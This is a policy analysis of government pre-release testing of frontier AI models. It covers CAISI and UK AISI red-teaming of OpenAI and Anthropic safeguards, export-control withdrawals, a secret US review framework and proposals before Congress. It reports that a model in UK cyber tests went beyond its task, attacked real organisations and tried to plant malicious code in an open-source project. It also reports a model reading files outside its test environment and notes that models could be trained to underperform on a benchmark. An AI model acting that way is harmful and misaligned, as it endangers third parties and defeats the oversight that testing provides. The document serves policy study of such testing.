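OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. The first concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI found two weaknesses in it that, in some circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. CAISI's staff first thought attackers could not exploit the weaknesses, then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day.

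CAISI had seen ChatGPT Agent early, but its team attacked the released version, so people were already using the product while the fault was unfixed.

In the second project, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI would probe a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to policy enforcement, and extra training for its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

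UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing an attack that worked on a wide range of requests required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before they finished.

This is better evidence than an approval rate in one respect, because the testers measured how hard the safeguard was to beat. But OpenAI does not say how many reports it acted on, so nobody outside the company can measure compliance as Hofer and colleagues did at the EMA.

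It is also hard to know what OpenAI would have found without help. The company mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and UK AISI still found over a dozen problems, which suggests the government testers added something. But they had advantages no criminal would have, because OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, let them read the written reasoning of its monitoring systems and switched off the bans that would normally have stopped them. The company says malicious users would have had much more trouble reaching some of these failures, so the number of reports probably overstates how much safer the public became.

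Anthropic let both institutes attack its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept giving them access afterwards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of weakness that the testers found, some before release and some after. Anthropic patched some individually. For one broad attack, it restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness.

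That redesign is the best evidence from 2025 against the sceptics' view that companies make only cheap or compulsory fixes. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had disclosed what the redesign cost or whether it delayed any release. OpenAI's one-day repair is much weaker evidence, since almost any company would make it.

NIST (2025) wrote that CAISI's work resulted in "concrete security improvements", but it referred readers to the two companies' posts for the details, so it was endorsing their accounts rather than providing a separate measurement.

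### The test that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity evaluations had acted against people uninvolved in the tests. The models were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that this happened in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

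Anthropic had already released Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. The fault was in the model's behavior rather than the filters around it, so it was much harder to patch.

UK AISI changed its own methods first. It stopped providing open internet access by default in its cyber tests. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also describes extensive work on containing and monitoring models during tests. Anthropic also paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls.

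The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in other companies' models. It recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's written reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Because any tester can adopt this recommendation, it is one of the few general lessons from government testing so far.

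In Anthropic's own simulations, the next version, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The problem was still far from fixed, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict behaviour in the real world. The incident may not have caused the improvement. UK AISI published its first report on 4 August and Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so Anthropic may have done much of the training before it learned of the incident.

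System cards, the long reports that developers publish with a new model, give some idea of how much such findings affect a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 says that the company ran most evaluations itself and that input from outside testers contributed to its decision to launch. One outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and released the model. The card for Mythos 5 describes the role of outside testers in almost the same words, and cites work by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that agreed with Anthropic's conclusions. Outside testers can evidently influence a launch, but the word "contributed" does not show whether they have ever postponed one.

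### Releases that Washington held up

In June 2026 the US government delayed models from both companies, but it did not use a testing agreement in either case.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of vetted partners. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the government's action an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

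After Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government acted after learning of this.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the fault was minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the one working demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for 19 days.

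If Anthropic is right, the fault gave attackers nothing new, yet customers lost a product for nearly three weeks and got back a slightly more irritating one. But Anthropic had good reason to play the fault down, and the account of CAISI's verdict also comes from Anthropic. Either way, the case fits the sceptics' prediction. Anthropic quickly made a fix that it thought hardly necessary, and that inconvenienced its users, while the government was keeping the company's best models off the market.

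Less than two weeks after the export controls, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time a US government had made such a request before a launch. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that agreeing was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

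The limited version opened on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared the names of customers with the government, which gave feedback on them. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

Some of that wait might have happened anyway, because OpenAI had planned two more weeks of attacks by human testers before the full launch. OpenAI had also judged that the model was below the highest cyber-risk level in its own safety framework. Nobody has published a fault that the extra government tests found, so it is difficult to argue that the 13 days made GPT-5.6 safer. The delay may have given officials time to satisfy themselves that the model was safe enough.

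Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported a source's claim that OpenAI had received a green light from the government, along with a White House official's denial that "No such permission is required or granted". The president's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing, and OpenAI could legally have refused. But it had just seen its main rival lose its two newest models overnight. Persuasion worked at the first attempt, as Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected when the government had such a penalty in reserve.

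In their pyramid of responses, though, companies know the rules and what will bring the next penalty. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, complained of an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime. A developer can't design a model to meet a standard that officials work out during the negotiation. The first stent makers faced the same problem at the FDA.

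OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a more regular arrangement. OpenAI did not want the process to become the "long-term default" and, in a separate policy statement, proposed that the federal government lead testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI. Anthropic called for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

In April, without this kind of pressure, Anthropic decided to keep the first Mythos model from the public. That decision is a counterexample to the idea that developers hold back only when the law makes them, but it provides little evidence about government testing, since Anthropic presented it as its own response to the model's capabilities.

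| Case | Fault found | Fault fixed | Release delayed or limited | General standard changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI and ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Yes, after release | Yes, in one business day | No | None reported |
| UK AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | Yes, in over a dozen reports | Some, with no total published | None reported | None reported |
| Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers, 2025 | Yes, before and after release | Yes, including one redesign | None reported | None reported |
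| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, by Amazon | Yes, under government pressure | Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days | Companies began drafting a shared scale |
| US request on GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None published | Not applicable | Limited for 13 days | No |
| UK AISI's cyber tests of Mythos 5, July 2026 | Yes, after release | Partly at best | None reported | UK AISI changed its methods and advised other evaluators |

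The last column is the weakest. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have proposed the shared scale in the fourth row for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Developers and governments could then agree on which jailbreaks are emergencies. If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the Commerce Department would at least have had the same four scores to discuss in their dispute.

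The scale could eventually serve the same purpose for AI models that the FDA's published criteria served for stents. It is still a draft, and the companies writing it would themselves be judged by it.

Anthropic also made promises of its own after the withdrawal. For models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help the testers. It will also set aside computing power for government research. These promises should improve the tests, but they don't bind other developers, and Anthropic can presumably withdraw them.

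### How much time testers get

The June order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Thirty days is enough for the automated and manual stages of UK AISI's pilot method, but it leaves little time for the longer studies with outside specialists, and even less for the developer to fix problems and have the model retested.

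Suppose, with invented figures, that testers have a 10% chance of finding a well-hidden fault in any one week. Their chance of finding it is then 34% within four weeks and 75% within thirteen weeks, which is about as long as UK AISI spent with OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

OpenAI concluded that continuing collaboration can go deeper and yield more than a single evaluation before release. Anthropic similarly thought that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests, though it saw value in those too. At critical times, it was in touch with the testers every day.

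Continuing access therefore only partly makes up for a short testing window, because a fault that testers find after release has already reached users. OpenAI and Anthropic can still repair it because they run these models on computers that they or their partners control, and can replace a safeguard for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that for copies people have already downloaded, so having only a short time to test before release matters most for open-weight models.

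### The dispute over British testing

In September 2026 UK AISI lost all pre-release access to at least some models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to American organisations. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. UK AISI did test Astra, the advanced model that OpenAI released the same week.

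The decision caused concern in Whitehall. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, linked it to fears of growing protectionism among American developers. Ticong asked why Mythos 5.1 was different, since Anthropic had let the institute test Mythos 5, which was also restricted.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior US official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that it had made the request "because they're American companies".

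Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied, though the company declined to comment. Anthropic may have had other reasons for leaving UK AISI out. It had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the July incident, and the pause could have affected UK AISI, whose test had gone wrong.

The request applied to more than one model. On 22 September, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that UK AISI would not get access to test them.

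Formally, the US government had asked only to review the models first. But if the American review ends just before launch, UK AISI has no time to do its own before release. It could still have examined the models later, but as Ticong pointed out, it would have missed the period when a developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the models.

According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation. On 9 October, the president's AI task force had announced that developers must report security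 incidents involving their models, a requirement that Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted since the spring.

The working relationship survived. On 23 October UK AISI and Anthropic published their separate investigations of the July incident side by side.

Sceptics see this as stronger evidence for their view than any fault the testers missed. UK AISI had found weaknesses and developers had praised its work, but it still could not require them to share their next model. British testing depended on the consent of the company and, as it turned out, of the company's home government.

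As supporters can point out, American officials still had access, so a model that Britain missed did not necessarily go untested. But the two institutes do not simply repeat each other's work. In 2025 CAISI found the faults in ChatGPT Agent, while UK AISI found different ones in OpenAI's biological safeguards. If only one institute had been testing, some of those faults would probably have lasted longer.

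### What the European Commission can require

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model without the developer's consent or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can extend to the source code.

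The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or withdraw or recall it from the European market. Developers that break the rules or refuse access face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

The CAISI and UK AISI agreements contain nothing comparable. The US government took two models off the market in June, but it used export controls, which govern foreigners' access to a model, not its safety. The order gave Anthropic no standard to meet. The Commission, by contrast, must act under a published law, and developers can challenge its decisions in court.

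Even so, the AI Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before they release a model, as a licensing system like the one for medicines would, so an evaluation may well begin when the model is already in use. The voluntary institutes often start earlier. A developer that knows an evaluation could lead to a fine may also be less willing to share the kind of unreleased prototypes and lists of known weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over in 2025.

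The law has probably begun to shape testing that looks voluntary. Anthropic hires or invites outside evaluators under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a California law on frontier AI. It was already using the framework for Mythos 5 in June, two months before the European Commission could fine anyone. Anthropic also lists its work with UK AISI, CAISI and METR among its voluntary commitments, so the same kind of testing now serves both those commitments and legal compliance. If Anthropic stopped using outside evaluators altogether, it might have to explain itself to a regulator, which was not the case when it signed its first agreement with the American institute in 2024.

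The Commission's authority covers only the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission might have had no right to examine it. Fable 5.1, the general-release version, has the same underlying model and would have been much harder to keep from European evaluators.

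## Who is included in government testing of AI models

Only a few AI developers take part in American government testing, and a presidential order of 2 June 2026 changed how officials choose them. Large developers help officials decide who gets a powerful new model first, under rules that most of the industry has never read, so critics who think consultation entrenches incumbents have a strong case here. But the same rules put most of the burden of testing on those developers, which could help new companies.

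### What the June order provides

President Trump almost signed a different version in May. O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that Trump postponed the signing because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. According to the lobbying firm BGR, he rejected the draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14.

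If those officials spoke for large developers, they were not trying to raise their rivals' costs by making the procedure heavier.

Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, works as follows:

1. Security officials and the Treasury develop a classified benchmark that measures how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
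2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies.

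These steps are all voluntary. The order rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, so a developer can release its model without taking any of them.

The government's 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March, and the order sets no limit on how long they could have it before the public does. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, and its partners had access 13 days before the public.

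The order does not name CAISI, which does most of the American testing. It gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, only a consulting role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers and already work with the agencies concerned. The federation concedes that another layer of review would take time and money.

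The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a start-up that officials do not choose as a trusted partner could not use it to sue for a place.

Lawyers doubt that the scheme will feel voluntary to the companies it covers. A legal summary on Mondaq warns that developers that stay out could face national security scrutiny and damage to their reputations. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects a voluntary framework to become a general standard of care if enough companies join. It adds that developers outside the United States may be reluctant to hand their models to an American intelligence agency. In *Reinforces Need for Congressional Action on Comprehensive Framework* (2026), the Association for Competitive Technology, a trade association for app developers, hopes that the scheme stays voluntary.

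### A framework for invited companies

The order left the details to a separate framework and gave officials 60 days to design it with developers. Officials met the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to staff from companies it had invited.

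Accounts differ on how many small companies took part. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cited a source who said that only a handful of companies attended. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. These accounts may not conflict, because the "smaller companies" in Forlini's list could be much smaller than Microsoft and still be fairly large.

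Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration had decided to show the details of its AI framework only to companies in the process. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

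That last condition could be expensive for a large AI company, which may want to use a new model in its own research before selling it. The condition could also improve safety, because people can misuse a model, or lose control of it, inside the company that built it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems it reveals.

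The missing definitions matter a great deal to entrants. Suppose, with invented scores, that the threshold is 70 on the NSA's benchmark. The leading closed model scores 80 this year and 95 next year, while a start-up's closed model scores 60 and then 75. If passing the threshold is enough, the framework will cover the start-up's model next year. If a covered model must also be state-of-the-art, the start-up's model may not be covered, because it will still be far behind the leader. Testing could therefore remain a burden on the largest developers or gradually spread to much smaller ones, depending on which interpretation officials adopt.

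Secrecy about which models are covered can cost money even for firms whose models never have to be tested. For example, five start-ups might each set aside $1 million to pay their staff through a possible 30-day wait, but only one of their models turns out to be covered. The other four could have spent the money on something else. Publishing the framework would only partly solve this problem, because the order also classifies the threshold. The start-ups can ask the government about a model under development, but by then they may already have raised their money and planned the launch.

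Many companies with less advanced models will probably have no contact with the framework. This spares them the expense, but officials will not get to know them. In Carpenter's model of drug approval, a regulator is slower to approve products from firms it doesn't know. If AI officials behave the same way, a start-up whose model eventually passes the threshold could face a harder review than OpenAI would. The framework is too new for anyone to know whether this happens.

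### The exemption for open-weight models

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, although section 3 of the order makes no such exception. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would concentrate on the best products from American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. People at the briefings said the framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release.

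The exemption should help companies trying to catch up, since they can release an open model without a 30-day review. But Nolan reports that some people in the industry fear it will hurt those companies, because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. A hospital choosing between two models might treat the review as a mark of quality, even if the testers never called the model safe. Admission to the FCA's sandbox may influence investors in a similar way.

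Letting open-weight developers volunteer for the same tests would be a simple remedy, but Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did.

The exemption helps large firms as well as small ones. Nvidia is one of the leading American developers of open-weight models, and its staff attended the White House meetings. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met President Trump and two cabinet members the week before, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). The timing is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, but it does not show that Huang asked for the exemption or that officials granted it for Nvidia's sake. The administration also wanted to avoid rules that might help China win the AI race.

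The case for exempting open-weight models is weaker on safety, because developers cannot recall them after release. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, which reduces the immediate danger. The exemption also covers models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Nolan says worry Washington most. But those companies might well have refused to submit their models to the NSA anyway.

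Officials told the industry in August that they might extend the framework to open models. That would close part of the safety gap but could expose smaller developers to costs they now avoid. An extension limited to models above the hacking threshold would affect fewer of these developers than one covering every open model.

### The campaign to publish the framework

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that the government might need to keep some parts secret, but wanted to see its standards, requirements and procedures. They also argued that Congress needed the text because it was considering laws on the same subject.

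The letter is good evidence of broad political support for openness, but weaker evidence that secrecy has hurt small developers. The signatories are advocacy groups, not AI companies, and they warned about a secret framework's possible effects without naming a company that had lost business because of it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework from four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group asked for a quick answer because new models were already going through the review.

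Some people in the AI business supported the suit, including a start-up investor (Chavez, 2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*) and the founder of a company that makes AI software for lawyers (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*).

In mid-September the government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought the records revealed the government's AI evaluation framework only "very partly". The government and Protect Democracy also reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

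The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index attached to the letter, which lists three kinds of record:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and confidential government deliberations or legal advice |
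| A draft executive order of 24 May, which discusses legal authority | 7 pages | Confidential government deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners, from 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The letter said that disclosing the information could cause "grave damage to national security". By early November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether these reasons were valid.

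Officials gave milder reasons in August. Sources told the Daily Signal that the administration cited national security and said the framework would keep changing. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. This implied that the framework was unclassified then, but the national security exemption in the October letter applies to classified information. The government may have classified the framework since August, or the official may have spoken imprecisely.

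Security is a good reason to hide the benchmark, because someone who knew exactly which hacking skills the NSA tests could train a model to do badly on those tests and keep its other abilities. It is a weaker reason to hide how a company applies, who makes the decision and how long it takes. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* makes a similar distinction, arguing that an attacker would learn little from these details. The FDA publishes its meeting procedures and deadlines while keeping companies' data confidential, and the White House could probably do something similar.

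Officials could publish a dated draft of the framework, marked as provisional, which would give other developers most of the information the invited companies already have. Publishing a framework that is still changing is harder because companies might rely on rules that officials soon replace. The companies in the briefings face the same risk, but they learn of changes sooner than everyone else.

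### Who gets the models first

According to the index, by 25 June officials were telling developers which trusted partners they had cleared. This was about five weeks before they finished the framework. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

Giving some organisations a model early can make everyone safer. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, a power company can use it to fix its systems before criminals get the same tool. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get cybersecurity help, so small institutions could benefit too.

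Choosing testers from developers' customer lists is quick, and the developers already know the people on them. But it favours organisations that already buy from a leading developer. A new security company that uses an open-weight model, or is still looking for its first supplier, would probably not be on any of the lists. An established competitor could spend several weeks using a much better model to find vulnerabilities and win clients.

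Early access is also a selling point for the developer. A bank that wants the next model early has a reason to buy from OpenAI or Anthropic rather than from a start-up whose customers officials have never considered. Ropes & Gray warned in June that the scheme might create a tier of companies with preferential access. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, publish criteria based on what a partner does, so that any organisation could check whether it qualified.

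The government can also refuse a customer the developer wants, so developers do not fully control joint selection. Without the government's involvement, they could choose early customers entirely for commercial reasons, as companies often do. Joint selection adds to entrenchment only if official clearance makes early access longer, more valuable or harder for outsiders to get.

Much of the case for entrenchment rests on effects that could follow from the American arrangements but that nobody has demonstrated:

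| Possible advantage for incumbents | What has happened | What critics fear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence over the rules | Three large developers commented on the draft framework | They shaped it to suit themselves |
| Knowledge of the rules | Invited companies have seen the framework, and most others have not | Entrants will misjudge what officials want |
| Early access | Officials have cleared partners drawn from customer lists | Those partners, and the developers that supply them, will pull ahead of rivals |
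| Official approval | The framework reportedly covers only closed models | Customers will avoid open models |
| Cost of testing | Anthropic and OpenAI bore the main delays of June and July | The cost will spread to start-ups |

The middle column is evidence of unequal influence and access, but not of reduced competition. After four months, any effect on competition would be hard to separate from the other barriers to entry, above all the cost of computing power.

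Investors are still backing new AI companies. In the same week as the White House briefing, four senior Google researchers announced they were leaving to start one called Discovery Loop. Its founders are famous and its investors include Google's parent company, Alphabet, so it is little evidence of an unknown start-up's prospects.

In June, the two leading developers had to withdraw or limit new models while smaller rivals could keep selling theirs, which gave customers a short-term reason to switch. These delays are evidence against the entrenchment theory, but the advantages that critics describe would take longer to appear and might outlast them.

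### The September accord

The next set of rules came from an even smaller group. In late September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). *Self-policing, internal checks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that companies would set up their own controls and submit them to internal and independent outside reviews.

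The accord applies to companies, while the framework applies to particular models. Nvidia therefore signed the accord even though its open-weight models are exempt from the framework. Microsoft did not sign, though it has a testing agreement with CAISI. No small developer signed either.

Trump soon afterwards announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work with the industry, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). (Super intelligence is the president's preferred name for AI.) In early December this task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

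| Deadline | What each company has promised |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | To have engaged an outside auditor, set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models, and published a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | To have adopted basic in-house standards for these safeguards and, if possible, to have had independent board members meet to check its compliance |

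These promises are more specific than anything in the testing agreements announced in 2024 and 2026. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor is useful. The companies have not agreed when the audits must finish, and the promises remain voluntary.

An auditor also has a conflict of interest when the company it audits hires it, because the company can choose a more lenient auditor next year if this one reports a serious fault. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but laws and professional standards restrain them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed testing by federally funded research centres, which would avoid this conflict, though the centres might be too cautious or too close to the security agencies that fund them.

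The accord requires nothing of companies that did not sign it, so it has not raised their costs. It could raise them later if insurers, large customers or legislators apply the six companies' standards to every developer, which would burden start-ups most. But the audits could help start-ups if they create a market of experienced auditors who publish methods any developer can use.

### CAISI and the White House

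CAISI could give small developers some of the knowledge that large ones gain from being tested. It already evaluates models from several companies, and it could publish the lessons without revealing the companies' secrets. But it has recently published less. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

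The centre is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director appointed in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now its acting director.

A small budget may favour incumbents. If a thorough evaluation cost $500,000 (an invented figure), CAISI could pay for only 20 a year, even if it spent its whole budget on them. Officials would sensibly use most of those evaluations for the most capable models, which large companies tend to make. A start-up that wanted an evaluation, perhaps to reassure customers, might not get one.

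Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal.

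Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June. The people who negotiate releases with companies would therefore also direct some of the model testers. Testers might find it harder to report a serious fault in a model the White House wanted released, or to clear a model from a company that was out of favour.

Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It might also help different parts of the government agree on what they want from developers, since a lack of agreement was a problem for Anthropic and OpenAI in June. The Associated Press reported these as expectations and did not describe any altered findings.

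If CAISI published its main findings on each model within a fixed time, interference would be easier to detect, because a missing or unusually mild report would attract attention.

### The choices before Congress

Congress could replace much of this with a law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place frontier AI oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. She told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Under the June order, the NSA makes the central decision, using a benchmark the public cannot see.

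A civilian agency could still consult the NSA about hacking, where intelligence officers know things other testers do not. But it would be better able to publish its procedures and consider dangers other than hacking. It could still become too close to the few companies it deals with, as Ayres and Braithwaite would warn. Civilian control alone would not help entrants if the agency kept its standards private.

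Some advocates of limited regulation dislike the present system for a different reason. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the 28 organisations behind the September letter, called it a "de facto licensing regime" that officials were devising in private. A law with published limits might partly satisfy this complaint, because companies would know what the government could demand. Thierer would probably still object if the law replaced voluntary testing with a formal licensing requirement.

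Legislators also have to decide which small developers to exempt. The June order covers models based on what they can do, so it could apply to a small company that built an exceptionally good hacking model. Americans for Responsible Innovation would instead limit reviews to companies above certain levels of spending or revenue. That would protect start-ups more reliably, but it would miss a dangerous model from a company below those levels.

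| Developer | Covered by a hacking threshold? | Covered by a size threshold? |
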